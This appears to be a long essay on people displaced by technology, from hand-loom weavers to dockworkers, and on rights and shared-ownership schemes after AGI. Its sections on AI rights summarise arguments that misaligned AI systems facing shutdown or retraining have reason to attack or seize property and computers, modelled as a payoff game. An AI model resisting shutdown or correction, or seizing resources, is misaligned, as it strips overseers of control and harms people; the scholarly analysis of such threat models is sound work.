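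The weavers had few ways to apply pressure. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and unions were illegal until 1824. Weavers struck in 1808 and 1818, but employers could replace them. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people, many of them weavers, met in Manchester to demand parliamentary reform, and cavalry charged the crowd.

Later generations recovered. Real wages across the British economy rose steadily from the mid- or late 1830s, although some economists, using a different price index, date the improvement earlier. Cotton factory workers gained little until about 1850, when a weaver who was 20 in 1806 would have been 64. Many working men in towns got the vote in 1867.

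### Who owned the commons?

In much of England before enclosure, farmers owned scattered strips of land in large open fields. Villagers also grazed animals on common land, or cut turf and gorse there for fuel. From about 1750, Parliament passed thousands of acts that divided this land into separate private farms. The owners of roughly three quarters of a parish's land, by value, had to agree. If a parish's land was worth £1,000, one person who owned £800 of it could therefore overrule forty neighbors who owned the rest.

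Commissioners then visited the parish and heard claims. People who could prove they owned a common right received land in exchange. But Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024) note in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* that some rights were much easier to establish than others, and that not everyone received compensation. A laborer might have kept a cow on the common for years only because nobody objected. If a laborer rented a cottage that carried a grazing right, the replacement land went to the cottage's owner.

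Even people who received land could struggle to keep it. Enclosure cost at least £12 an acre on average for lawyers, surveyors, fences and roads. Someone with 20 acres owed about £240, nearly five years' income from a farm that size, due at the time of enclosure. Many small owners probably had to sell. The historian J. M. Neeson found that the number of small landowners fell by 21 percent in Northamptonshire parishes after enclosure but did not change in parishes that were not enclosed, according to an earlier version of Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer's paper (2022).

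Heldring and colleagues compared parishes where a bill's chances depended on how strictly local members of Parliament applied the rules. In those parishes, enclosure raised wheat yields by 45 percent. It also made landownership more unequal, raising the Gini coefficient by 0.22 when the average was already 0.74. These parishes had more to gain than most, and the paper estimates that the average yield gain across all parishes was 75 to 78 percent smaller, or roughly 10 percent. Earlier estimates range from the economic historian Robert Allen's 1.9 percent to the 50 percent that the farming writer Arthur Young reported in 1808.

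Landowners clearly gained. Rents on land owned by charities rose by about a quarter, and the large landowners who pushed for enclosure benefited for decades before industrial wealth overtook theirs. Most historians now think that the commissioners were scrupulous and that there was little corruption, although Karl Marx called enclosure robbery. Enclosure is therefore a particularly good example of people losing a livelihood while officials respected every right the law recognised.

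More people left enclosed parishes than comparable open ones. Marx argued that enclosure drove them into the factories, and the 1851 census partly supports this. Migrants from enclosed parishes were more likely than other migrants to move to industrial areas, but no more likely to work in manufacturing. Their children and grandchildren, like the weavers', shared in the slow rise in wages.

### Operators and dial telephones

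In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next two decades, AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, equipped more than half of the network with machinery that let callers dial numbers themselves. The operators had no legal claim to their jobs, so AT&T could replace them without any change in the law.

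AT&T usually switched each smaller city to dialing all at once, but different cities switched at different times. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses these differences in timing to compare telephone operators in cities that had switched with operators elsewhere, and both groups with similar women in other jobs. It follows the women from one census to the next, using family-tree records to trace those who had married and changed their names.

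After a city switched, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 percent. Operators who were over 25 at the start of the decade were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at the end of it than otherwise expected. Among operators of all ages who still had jobs, the switch made them about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation. The average penalty was modest, around 5 percent of an occupation's typical pay, partly because many women would have left the job within ten years anyway.

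In a government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 were working for the telephone company again a year later, 33 had found jobs in other industries, and 27 had done neither. Many of those who found work had been unemployed for a time and earned less than before.

Young women who entered the labor market later did much better. They were as likely to have a job as earlier cohorts, even though the switch had removed about 2 percent of young women's jobs in these cities. More of them became typists and secretaries, or worked in restaurants. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence that wages fell significantly.

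Operators also lost bargaining power, only partly because of automation. In April 1919 thousands of them went on strike in New England, stopped most of the region's telephone service for six days and won a raise. In the early 1920s, before most cities had dial telephones, company-controlled unions replaced the independent ones. Automation then made strikes less effective. When some 350,000 telephone workers walked out in 1947, people with dial telephones could still make local calls.

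### From property claims to a recording ban

Radio stations in the 1930s could play records instead of hiring a band. The bandleader Fred Waring stopped recording in 1932 so that his records would not compete with his radio show. According to Mostly IP History's *Fred Waring and the Pennsylvanian Litigation*, in 1935 he helped found an association of performers, whose members included Bing Crosby, and worked with them to sue over broadcasts of their records. Waring won in Pennsylvania in 1937.

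Another bandleader, Paul Whiteman, was less successful in New York. Some of his records were labeled "Not Licensed for Radio Broadcast", but a station bought them from a dealer and played them anyway. A trial judge ordered it to stop. On appeal, Judge Learned Hand reversed the order in *RCA Mfg. Co. v. Whiteman* (1940). Hand was willing to assume that a conductor could own rights in a performance. But he reasoned that copyright was only a power to prevent copying, and the station had copied nothing, because it had played records that Whiteman and his record company had made and sold.

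Whiteman also argued that the station was competing unfairly. Hand replied that a person may put great skill and labor into something that benefits only the public, and that Congress would have to extend copyright to provide any remedy. Congress did so 32 years later, but Copyhype's *Equity will not bear witness to such a travesty of justice* (2012) notes that federal copyright covered only recordings made from 1972 onwards. In 2012, federal copyright still gave performers no right to payment when an ordinary radio station played their records.

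A victory for Whiteman might not have helped most musicians. If record companies had sold broadcasting licences under the right he claimed, the money would have gone to them and a few stars, with little going to violinists whom stations had stopped hiring.

The American Federation of Musicians, a union, got further when its members stopped making records in August 1942. Stations could still play old records, but record companies needed musicians for new songs, and some recorded singers backed only by other voices. The federal government sued under antitrust law and lost because the courts regarded the ban as a labor dispute. Decca settled in September 1943, and RCA Victor and Columbia held out until November 1944.

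The companies agreed to pay a small royalty on each record into a union fund, which hired musicians to give free public concerts. This arrangement resembled a levy that pays creators as a group, except that it came from a strike. Unlike a property right, it helped musicians who had never made a record.

In 1947 Congress prohibited employers from paying into union-run funds like this one, and the union got a new fund, under an independent trustee, only after a second recording ban in 1948. In 1956 recording musicians in Los Angeles rebelled against the union's leaders, partly because payments they thought they had earned were going to the fund. Occasional concerts also could not replace the steady jobs musicians had once had in theater and radio orchestras.

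### Buying out the dockworkers' rules

A contract protected West Coast dockworkers. It limited how much cargo a crane could lift at once, set the size of work crews, and sometimes required dockworkers to handle the same cargo more than once. These rules made mechanisation less worthwhile, and employers couldn't easily remove them without the consent of the union, which had closed the coast's ports for about three months in 1934 and did so again in 1948.

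In October 1960 the two sides made a trade. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers change working methods and introduce labor-saving machines, as long as they protected safety and did not force individuals to work harder. In return, employers paid $5 million a year into a fund for five and a half years, which came to $29 million with the $1.5 million already collected.

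The fund guaranteed each fully registered worker pay for a set number of hours a week if the new methods reduced the available work. The guarantee did not cover work lost to a fall in trade, and payments would shrink if the money ran short. Employers could also reduce their contributions by up to $13,650, their entire daily obligation, for each day that dockworkers stopped work in breach of the agreement.

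FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history, estimates that the agreement saved the industry about $200 million between 1960 and 1966. The fund was about a seventh of that, though the dockworkers also received wage increases and greater job security. Their attitude to machines also changed. According to Air Freight News, the union demanded in 1963 that employers supply more forklifts and mechanise faster, because its members were handling more cargo without enough equipment.

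Only people who were fully registered in 1960 shared in the fund. Casual workers got nothing from it, and neither did young people who might have become dockworkers if the ports had kept needing as many. Workers who registered later have been very well paid. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights* puts average 2024 earnings for full-time registered workers at $243,000. This is the employers' figure and excludes casual and part-time workers, but it suggests that a group can keep its bargaining power for decades after mechanisation if it can still close a port.

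### Who had to agree?

None of these groups used a legal right to keep a cheaper method out for long, but what they received for losing their rights varied greatly. The dockworkers' rules prevented employers from saving about $200 million, and only the union could waive those rules, so the employers had good reason to pay. The textile statutes may also have prevented large savings, but Parliament could repeal them without the workers' consent, and the employers paid nothing. A right that cannot stop a new technology may therefore still force the technology's owners to share the gains, provided that they can't get someone else to cancel the right.

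The commoners' experience suggests that the power to stop work is not the only thing that matters. They could not halt production, yet those with recognised rights received land. The landowners in Parliament had good reason to respect property, including small holdings, even though they let large owners overrule small ones. Villagers who relied on custom had no title to exchange for land and usually no vote.

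The musicians and dockworkers won the best settlements. Both groups could still withhold something employers needed, but they also lived in a much richer country than the weavers, could vote, and belonged to legal unions. Any of these advantages might explain why they did better. The telephone operators' case helps a little to narrow down the explanation, because they also lived in the twentieth-century United States and could vote from 1920, but got no comparable settlement. However, their independent unions had disappeared, and so many operators left within a few years that organizing would have been difficult anyway.

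These five cases were chosen because historians have studied them, so they are not a representative sample. Groups that lose their legal protection attract more attention than groups that keep it. Doctors and lawyers, for instance, have for generations used licensing rules to exclude competitors. Including such groups might show that legal rights survive much more often than these cases suggest.

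### The next generation's work

Power looms made cloth cheaper, enclosure probably increased the harvest, and containers greatly reduced the cost of shipping, so the harm to displaced people does not show that society should have kept the old methods. In principle, these gains could have paid for much more generous treatment of the people who lost out.

The descendants of all five groups had other work, though it did not always come in time for the people who were displaced. When machines took over spinning in the late eighteenth century, cheap yarn created so much work for hand-loom weavers that many former spinners took up weaving. Acemoglu and Johnson think this experience encouraged the economist David Ricardo's early confidence in machines. In 1819 Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. By 1821, after the weavers' pay had collapsed, he had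 changed his mind, and wrote in a letter that there would be no demand for labor if machines could do all the work people did.

Local conditions also mattered for the young women who could no longer become telephone operators. Feigenbaum and Gross found that job losses seemed to outweigh the growth of new jobs in cities dominated by manufacturing and in places where the Great Depression had weakened demand for workers. Elsewhere, offices had new work for people who could type. If AI could do both the old jobs and the new ones, losses could outweigh new jobs in every city.

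## Could new rights, for people or for AI systems, fill the gap?

Hohfeld thought that whether to back a liberty with a claim was a question of policy. If so, an obvious reply to the argument about lawful competition is that present rights may be too narrow, and legislatures could give people a new claim that applies when AI replaces them.

A new right would help the translator only if someone had to honor it, its remedy was worth having, and there was some reason for it to last if its holders lost their influence. Cornell's idea that people can be wronged without having a right violated doesn't solve this problem, because it still requires a rival who has broken a rule.

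### The right to work

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, seems to contain the right the translator lacks. Article 6 recognises everyone's right to the chance to earn a living by work they freely choose or accept. Article 15 adds a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. More than 170 countries have joined the treaty, but the United States, which signed it in 1977, has never ratified it.

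Both claims are against governments, not employers or AI companies. A government must work toward fulfilling them with the resources it has, but it does not have to fulfill them immediately. The UN committee that interprets the treaty wrote in 2005 that the right to work is not an unconditional right to get a job. Article 15 suits an automated economy better, since people can benefit from science without working. But it does not specify how much they must benefit, so a government could argue that free access to an AI doctor is enough.

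A 2005 Indian law made a version of the right to work enforceable. Each rural household could demand up to 100 days of unskilled manual work a year. If officials didn't provide the work within 15 days, the state government owed the applicant an allowance of at least a quarter of the wage for the first 30 days and at least half after that. Applicants didn't have to show that anyone had wronged them. But participating households averaged about 50 days of work a year, and officials rarely paid the allowance.

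Tens of millions of households used the program, but their votes did not stop Parliament from replacing the law in December 2025. The new law offers 125 days of work but lets the central government cap what it spends in each state. A group without votes or economic value could expect worse treatment. Guaranteed work would also make less sense if machines could do it for almost nothing, because the wage would be a basic income that people had to do unnecessary work to collect.

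### Benefits as property

In "The New Property" (1964), the American law professor Charles Reich argued that much of people's wealth now came from the government, as benefits, licences, contracts and public jobs. Officials could often withdraw this wealth almost at will. For example, Ephram Nestor had paid into Social Security for 19 years, but the government stopped his pension after deporting him for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. In 1960 the US Supreme Court ruled that he had no property right to the pension. Reich wanted the law to protect such benefits in the same way as property, so that people who depended on the government could still defy it.

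The Supreme Court moved toward Reich's view in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), citing his work. It held that New York could not cut off people's welfare payments without first giving them a hearing. This right applies against the government, and it guarantees a fair procedure, with payments continuing until the hearing is decided. It would be valuable to someone living on a basic income if an official wanted to punish them for criticism.

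It would not stop a legislature from abolishing the basic income. In 1996 Congress replaced the main federal welfare program for families, the one at issue in *Goldberg*, and the new law stated that no individual or family was entitled to assistance.

### A human decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right that concerns decisions rather than income. Article 22 bars organisations from using automated processing alone to make decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, unless the person explicitly consents, a law authorises it or a contract requires it. People who consented or made a contract can still demand that a human intervene, and can contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court extended the right to credit scores that lenders rely on heavily.

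This right protects the person affected by a decision, not the person who used to make it. Suppose 100 loan officers each decide 1,000 applications a year, and a bank replaces them with AI. If 2 percent of applicants ask for a human review, the bank needs only two officers to handle the 2,000 reviews a year. The right also covers only decisions about individuals, so it would not stop a minister from taking an AI system's advice on what the law should be.

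Governments may come to see the right as an unnecessary cost, especially if AI decisions are better. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies automate contract decisions even when a person could have made them.

### Payment for data

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl want technology companies to pay people for the data they use to train their systems. People would have a legal claim for money against the companies that profit from AI.

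If AI companies paid $100 billion a year for data, divided equally among the world's roughly 6 billion internet users, each user would receive about $17. Paying each of them $10,000 would cost $60 trillion, about half of the world's annual output. No company would pay that much for people's messages and photographs, so the payment would in effect be a tax on AI, with the proceeds shared equally.

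Lanier and Weyl propose organisations that would bargain over data as unions bargain over wages. Such an organisation could withhold new data but not the data companies already have, so its bargaining power would last only as long as AI systems needed new data from people.

### Why give AI systems rights?

Some legal scholars think people would be safer if AI systems had rights too. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein published in the *Virginia Law Review* in June 2026, proposes that capable AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue, as companies already can. The argument concerns "misaligned" AGI, meaning AGI that pursues goals people don't want, and it doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

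A company that owns an AI system whose goals differ from the company's can lawfully switch it off or retrain it, and will usually want to, because the system would waste expensive computing power on those goals. The system therefore has a reason to attack first, and the threat of punishment does little to deter it when it already expects to lose everything.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between people and AI systems. An "attack" is anything, including a shutdown, that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals. Their numbers are illustrative.

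| What happens | People get | AI systems get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Only people attack | 5,000 | 0 |
| Only AI systems attack | 0 | 5,000 |
| Neither attacks, and they do not trade | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Neither attacks, and they trade 1,667 times | 5,001 | 5,001 |
| Neither attacks, and they trade 10,000 times | 30,000 | 30,000 |

Without trade, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the other side is peaceful, attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000. If the other side attacks, attacking brings 1,000 instead of nothing. Both sides therefore attack, and each ends up with 1,000.

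A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts can enforce small deals. Suppose an AI system designs a vaccine in return for computing time. Each side would like to take what it was promised and give nothing back, but a court can penalize a side that cheats, so both keep the deal and gain 3 each. That is far less than the 5,000 a side could gain by attacking, but they can trade again, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than 5,000.

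A right not to be deleted would be less effective, because it takes from people whatever it gives to AI systems. AI systems would suspect people of planning to revoke it. It could also be impossible to make the right generous enough. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up more than 1,000 for AI systems to do better by obeying than rebelling, and keep more than 3,000 to benefit from the arrangement themselves. Together, those amounts come to more than 4,000, which exceeds the 3,999 available.

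The calculation for repeated trade leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed. But sometimes no number of trades is enough. If the first trade is worth 3 and each later one counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, and attacking is still worth more. The result is the same if there is a 0.1 percent chance after each trade that people will have nothing left to sell. Peace therefore depends on frequent trade and on people remaining useful for a long time.

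Even when people and AI systems can trade, neither side wants to be the only peaceful one, so both may still attack. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights before AI systems become dangerous, to show that people intend to cooperate.

### The fear of being next

Assadi's argument doesn't require people to be useful. It relies on AI owners respecting human property because they want their own to be secure.

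In the AXRP interview, Assadi imagines an economy in which stronger and weaker AI systems share the work, and the stronger ones seize people's property because people no longer produce anything. The weaker systems would have reason to oppose the seizure, or to demand higher wages afterwards, because they too will become obsolete one day and may by then have savings that could be seized too.

Assadi's evidence that insecure property harms an economy comes from Russia, where the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all land and factories after the revolution and industrial output fell by 80 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation can't explain the whole collapse.

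The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that the strongest AI systems might seize the weaker ones' computers to run copies of themselves, which no human conqueror could do. Assadi replied that the weaker systems could threaten to destroy the computers first. They agreed that nobody knows how easy this would be.

*Give AIs a stake in the future*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, argues that obeying the law should be in AI systems' interest, because governments can tax those systems to fund a basic income only while the systems accept the law.

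### Losing by trade

These arguments are about theft and violence, but the translator lost every client without either. If AI systems could own property, they might likewise acquire most of the world's wealth by selling better products and investing the proceeds.

The profits of an AI service now belong to its human shareholders. If AI systems could keep those profits, they could become the faster-growing owners in the earlier table, whose share of all wealth rose from 5 percent to 83 percent in 30 years.

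Peace doesn't guarantee people a large share either. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40 percent from fighting, so each should prefer any peaceful deal that gives it more. If AI systems grew strong enough to win 95 percent of the time, people could expect only 4 percent from a war, which is 5 percent of the remaining 80. Both sides would still gain from peace, but people might have to accept a deal that gives them little more than 4 percent.

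Salib and Goldstein reply that comparative advantage could keep people in paid work even if AI were better at everything. They imagine an AI system whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible with a limited supply of chips. Using chips to steer repair robots would leave fewer for finding primes, so the system pays people to maintain its servers, perhaps with the formula for a vaccine. The better it gets at finding primes, the more primes it would give up for each hour of chip time spent on repairs, and the more it gains by hiring people.

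Comparative advantage keeps people employed only if they don't need the resource that AI systems lack. An AI system short of energy would do the work itself if it used less energy than a human worker, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it might then let people starve. Even when AI systems are short of chips instead, comparative advantage keeps people employed but doesn't guarantee them any particular share of the economy.

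Another reply is that the things people still make could become relatively expensive, which economists call the Baumol effect. Suppose a household spends $90 a month on things AI can make and $10 on things only people can make. If AI lowers the price of the first group by 90 percent and the household buys the same things as before, it spends $9 on AI products and $10 on human ones, so the human share rises from 10 percent to 53 percent. But if the household buys ten times as many AI products, the human share stays at 10 percent. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the effect depends on how readily buyers substitute between AI and human products. It also depends on who the buyers are, since AI systems with their own money might buy computer chips rather than live music.

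### Taxing AI owners

Governments could tax AI systems' wealth and share the proceeds. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) suggest in *How to Count AIs* that such taxes might do less harm than taxes on people. People may choose leisure over work when the state takes more of their pay, while AI systems may have no desire for leisure.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider an economy in which autonomous AGI systems produce most of the value and use a growing share of the resources. Taxing what people consume might then raise too little revenue. They compare taxing the AI systems to harvesting, where taking more now leaves less to grow, and find that the right tax rate depends on how much people prefer income now to income later.

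Suppose AI systems own $1 trillion, which grows 20 percent a year before tax. An annual tax of 15 percent of their wealth raises $150 billion in the first year and leaves the wealth growing at 5 percent. A 5 percent tax raises only $50 billion in the first year but leaves the wealth growing at 15 percent, so after about 12 years it raises more each year than the higher tax. A patient public might therefore choose the lower rate, but AI systems' share of all wealth would then grow much faster.

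Salib and Goldstein expect governments to keep such taxes moderate even if AI systems can't vote. Foreign companies can't vote either, and few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because that would destroy the gains from trade. Moderate taxes would reassure AI owners, but they would also do less to preserve people's share.

Property would also give AI systems something to lose, so the law could deter them with fines. Salib and Goldstein would use fines to stop AI systems from investing in weapons or political influence, or from improving their own abilities without human oversight. Such rules address the objection more directly than trade does, but they depend on governments remaining willing to enforce them against the economy's richest owners.

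A small share of a huge economy could still make people rich. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that AI workers might speed up growth as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and that giving AGI property and contract rights would lay the groundwork for better economic outcomes. If this is right, people could end up like the aristocrats' descendants, living better than before but with much less influence.

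### Companies that AI runs and people own

Arbel and colleagues make a different proposal, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which would let AI systems use property without becoming its final owners. An A-corp could own assets, make contracts and go to court like any company, but AI systems would manage it. The law would require it to have human owners and to disclose who they were.

The main purpose is to establish who is responsible when AI causes harm. An AI manager would sign the company's actions with a digital key. It could give other AI systems limited permissions, for example to spend up to $100. Investigators could then trace a harmful action to a particular company, whose assets would be available to pay for the damage. The AI managers would have reason to avoid such losses, because they need the company's money and computing power to pursue their goals.

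Human ownership partly answers the objection about trade, since the profits of an A-corp belong to people however fast it grows. But it also weakens the case for peace, because AI managers have little to lose by rebelling if the owners can withdraw all the profits and close the company. Arbel and colleagues note that owners might choose to pay successful AI managers a kind of salary by letting them use some of the company's assets for their own goals. Letting the managers keep more would give them a stronger reason to obey the law, but more of the economy would then serve AI systems instead of people.

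The design doesn't determine which people own the companies. The translator would receive profits only by buying or being given a stake. Arbel and colleagues answer the charge that A-corps would disempower people with the question "Compared to what?" They argue that a few AI companies may collect most of the gains from automation anyway. That is a fair defence of A-corps, but the translator would still need redistribution.

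### A claim on the state

Germany recognizes a right that comes closer to what displaced people need. In 2010 its Constitutional Court held that everyone in need has a claim against the state for the means to live with dignity and take some part in social, cultural and political life. The court let the legislature set the amount, but required it to calculate the amount openly and keep it in line with the country's level of development. In 2019 the court struck down rules that cut benefits by 60 or 100 percent when unemployed people failed to cooperate with job centers.

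The claim would survive some loss of political influence, because the court based it on human dignity and the social state, two principles that Germany's constitution forbids anyone to amend. Enforcing it would still require independent judges and officials who obey them.

Someone who loses a career to an honest competitor can use this right without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. The money normally comes from taxes, and the courts become involved only if the state fails to pay enough. Such a right to income is already a structural protection, written as a claim-right. The argument that rights can't help against lawful competition is therefore much stronger for claims against competitors than for claims against the state. But Germany's right guarantees only a minimum, and people could receive it in full while owning almost nothing.

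## Which forms of shared ownership would give people income and control without work?

Germany's right to a minimum income would cover the translator's rent and food, but other people would still own the AI systems and decide how to use them. Advocates of shared ownership want people to have some control over capital as well as an income from it. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control each would give, from least to most.

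### From gifts to kill switches

| Arrangement | How it works | Who could end it | What might stop them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philanthropy | Owners of AI and robots give money to everyone else | The owners | Pressure from other owners |
| Universal basic income | The government taxes firms or owners and pays everyone cash | The legislature | Voters |
| Public wealth fund | The government owns shares and spends or distributes the income | The legislature | Voters, or a constitution that protects the fund |
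| Universal basic capital | Each citizen owns shares or other income-producing assets | The legislature, or citizens who sell | Courts, or a ban on sale |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Each citizen can also shut down particular machines | Anyone able to disable the switches | The threat of a shutdown |

Philanthropy could last if rich owners refused to cooperate with any owner who stopped giving. Trammell and Ho know of no one who proposes relying on this, since the rich could renegotiate.

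A basic income gives people control only through elections, in which they can vote for legislators who tax and regulate the firms that operate in their country. The payments don't weaken those firms' incentive to automate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests funding a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. Nayebi (2025) calculates in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* that AI profits could pay for a basic income of 11 percent of GDP once AI is five to six times as productive as earlier automation.

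A public fund also has a shareholder's rights. If an AI company moves abroad to avoid tax, the fund still receives its dividends and can still vote on who runs it. Universal basic capital gives those rights directly to citizens, so they don't depend on officials to pass on the money. But citizens may have less influence this way. A fund with a quarter of a company's votes can change its policy, while millions of people with a few shares each may not bother to vote.

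Trammell and Ho include kill switches mainly to show what very strong control would look like. Each citizen would own particular equipment and could turn it off, much as workers withhold their labor in a strike. But switching off one data center would achieve little if others had spare capacity, just as a strike achieves little if AI can replace the workers. Criminals might also seize the switches, and Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the risks are immense.

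Governments could instead pay cash and let people buy shares themselves. Trammell and Ho give three reasons that might fail. People used to living on wages may save too little, and small savers can't invest in many private companies. Widespread ownership might also make it harder for a few owners to dominate politics, which would protect everyone, including people who own nothing. Trammell and Ho add that fears about basic income may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already support many people who don't work.

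### What a quarter of the capital would pay

Suppose capital earns 60 percent of national income, and a public fund owns a quarter of the country's capital and gets the average return. The fund would receive 15 percent of national income (0.6 × 0.25). If national income is $90,000 per person, that is $13,500 per person each year. If the fund reinvests a third, it can pay each person $9,000, or $36,000 to a family of four.

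The payment rises as work loses its value. If capital earned 40 percent of the same income, the fund could pay $6,000 after reinvesting a third. If AGI doubled income per head and capital earned 90 percent of it, the fund could pay $27,000.

Reinvesting a third of the fund's income may not preserve people's economic influence. If capital returns 10 percent a year, the fund grows by 3.3 percent a year, while the holdings of owners who reinvest everything grow by 10 percent. After 20 years, the fund's share of all capital would fall from 25 percent to about 9 percent. To keep its share, the fund would have to reinvest as large a part of its income as other owners do, and pay people less in the meantime.

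### How a state could get the shares

The state could buy the shares. At a 10 percent return, a quarter of the capital in the example would cost $135,000 a person, or one and a half years of national income. If the state borrowed the whole sum at 5 percent, it would pay $6,750 of the $13,500 annual return in interest. Lenders would probably charge a higher rate for so much debt, and buying so many shares would raise their price.

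A tax paid in shares would let the government acquire stock without borrowing. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take half the stock of the largest American AI companies in a single transfer. The threshold for inclusion is $200 million in annual sales, according to Fortune (2026). Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000.

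The division is correct, as 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of 343 million people. But many AI companies pay tiny dividends or none, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise the money. If it sold 5 percent of its holdings every year, half would be left after about 14 years. Sanders's office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses if they lost value. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but if their price halved, the annual payment would fall to about $500.

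The tax would have other drawbacks. Investors who had just lost half their stock might fear a second transfer and invest in foreign companies instead. Opponents would probably also challenge it as a direct tax, which the US Constitution generally requires Congress to divide among the states by population. Still, in a June survey cited by Schena (2026), about seven in ten Americans supported transferring half of AI companies' stock to a public fund.

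A government can also ask for shares in return for something a company wants, such as a grant, a contract or a permit for a data center. In August 2025 the US government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded. The government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so the public got a share of any profits but very little control.

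OpenAI has discussed giving the US government 5 percent of the company, according to *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). The stake would be worth $42.5 billion at the $850 billion valuation given in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). Paying out 5 percent of that value each year would give each American about $6 a year.

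Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies making voluntary gifts may be seeking insurance against regulation. A government that profits from OpenAI would have a reason to regulate it less strictly.

OpenAI has also proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would include citizens who own no investments, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". Tech Policy Press complains that the fund's mechanisms are vague. The complaint is fair, because nobody can judge how much the fund would cost, or who would pay, without knowing how it would get its shares.

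### Alaska's shrinking dividend

Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident an equal annual dividend from part of the earnings of a public fund, the Alaska Permanent Fund. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of oil royalties and similar income into the fund. The constitution protects the principal, but the legislature may spend the earnings.

In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut Alaska's dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022 per resident. A state senator and two former legislators sued. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that residents had no right to the money until the legislature appropriated it. Under the formula in state law, the 2025 dividend would have been about $3,800, but the state paid $1,000. The first dividend was also $1,000, but that sum bought more than three times as much then.

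In 1999, 83 percent of Alaska voters opposed spending the Permanent Fund's earnings on government. But the state has no income tax, so every year the fund's dividend competes with schools and other services for the same money. The constitutional protection of the fund's principal has held much better than the voters' preference about its earnings, so a fund meant to support people without wages would need a constitutional rule for its payments as well.

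### Accounts for children

The Trump Account, which opened in July 2026, is the nearest thing the United States has to universal basic capital. Any citizen under 18 can have one, and the federal government puts in $1,000 for children born from 2025 to 2028. Senator Ted Cruz said the accounts would make "every child and every American a capitalist" (White House, *President Trump Rings in Trump Accounts with Historic Opening Bell Ceremony*, 2026). Families had opened 7 million accounts by the end of July (Bramwell, *IRS Issues Proposed Regs on Eligible Investments for Trump Accounts*, 2026).

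If the $1,000 grows 7 percent a year, it will be worth about $3,400 after 18 years. A 4 percent payout would then provide about $135 a year. Families may add up to $5,000 a year, and a family that adds the maximum every year would have about $170,000 more after 18 years at the same growth rate. The accounts could therefore widen the gap between rich and poor children.

The account can hold only index funds until the end of the year in which the child turns 17, according to the IRS. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's proposals, recommends making such accounts available to more people and allowing the accounts to hold stakes in AI companies. Anthropic would also consider basic income and public wealth funds if unemployment reached unprecedented levels.

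Small stakes give their owners little control. *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, plans to give one $165 share to each of about two million children. Each of these shares has one vote, while shares in another class have more votes each.

The children can also generally withdraw the money from age 18, though they owe income tax and may owe a 10 percent penalty before age 59½, according to Axios' *Trump accounts launch in 2026* (2026).

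### Shares that nobody may sell

A legislature could make the shares inalienable. People would hold them but, as with votes, couldn't sell or transfer them even if both sides wanted a deal. In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed compared inalienability with two other ways of protecting what people have. Under a property rule, a buyer must pay a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, someone can take the thing without the owner's consent but must pay what a court decides it is worth.

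Calabresi and Melamed thought inalienability could be justified when a sale harms outsiders or when people need protection from their own choices. Both reasons apply here. A family might sensibly sell its shares to pay for an operation, but if most families did so, a few buyers could end up controlling the economy. A seller with no wage would also struggle to buy the shares back.

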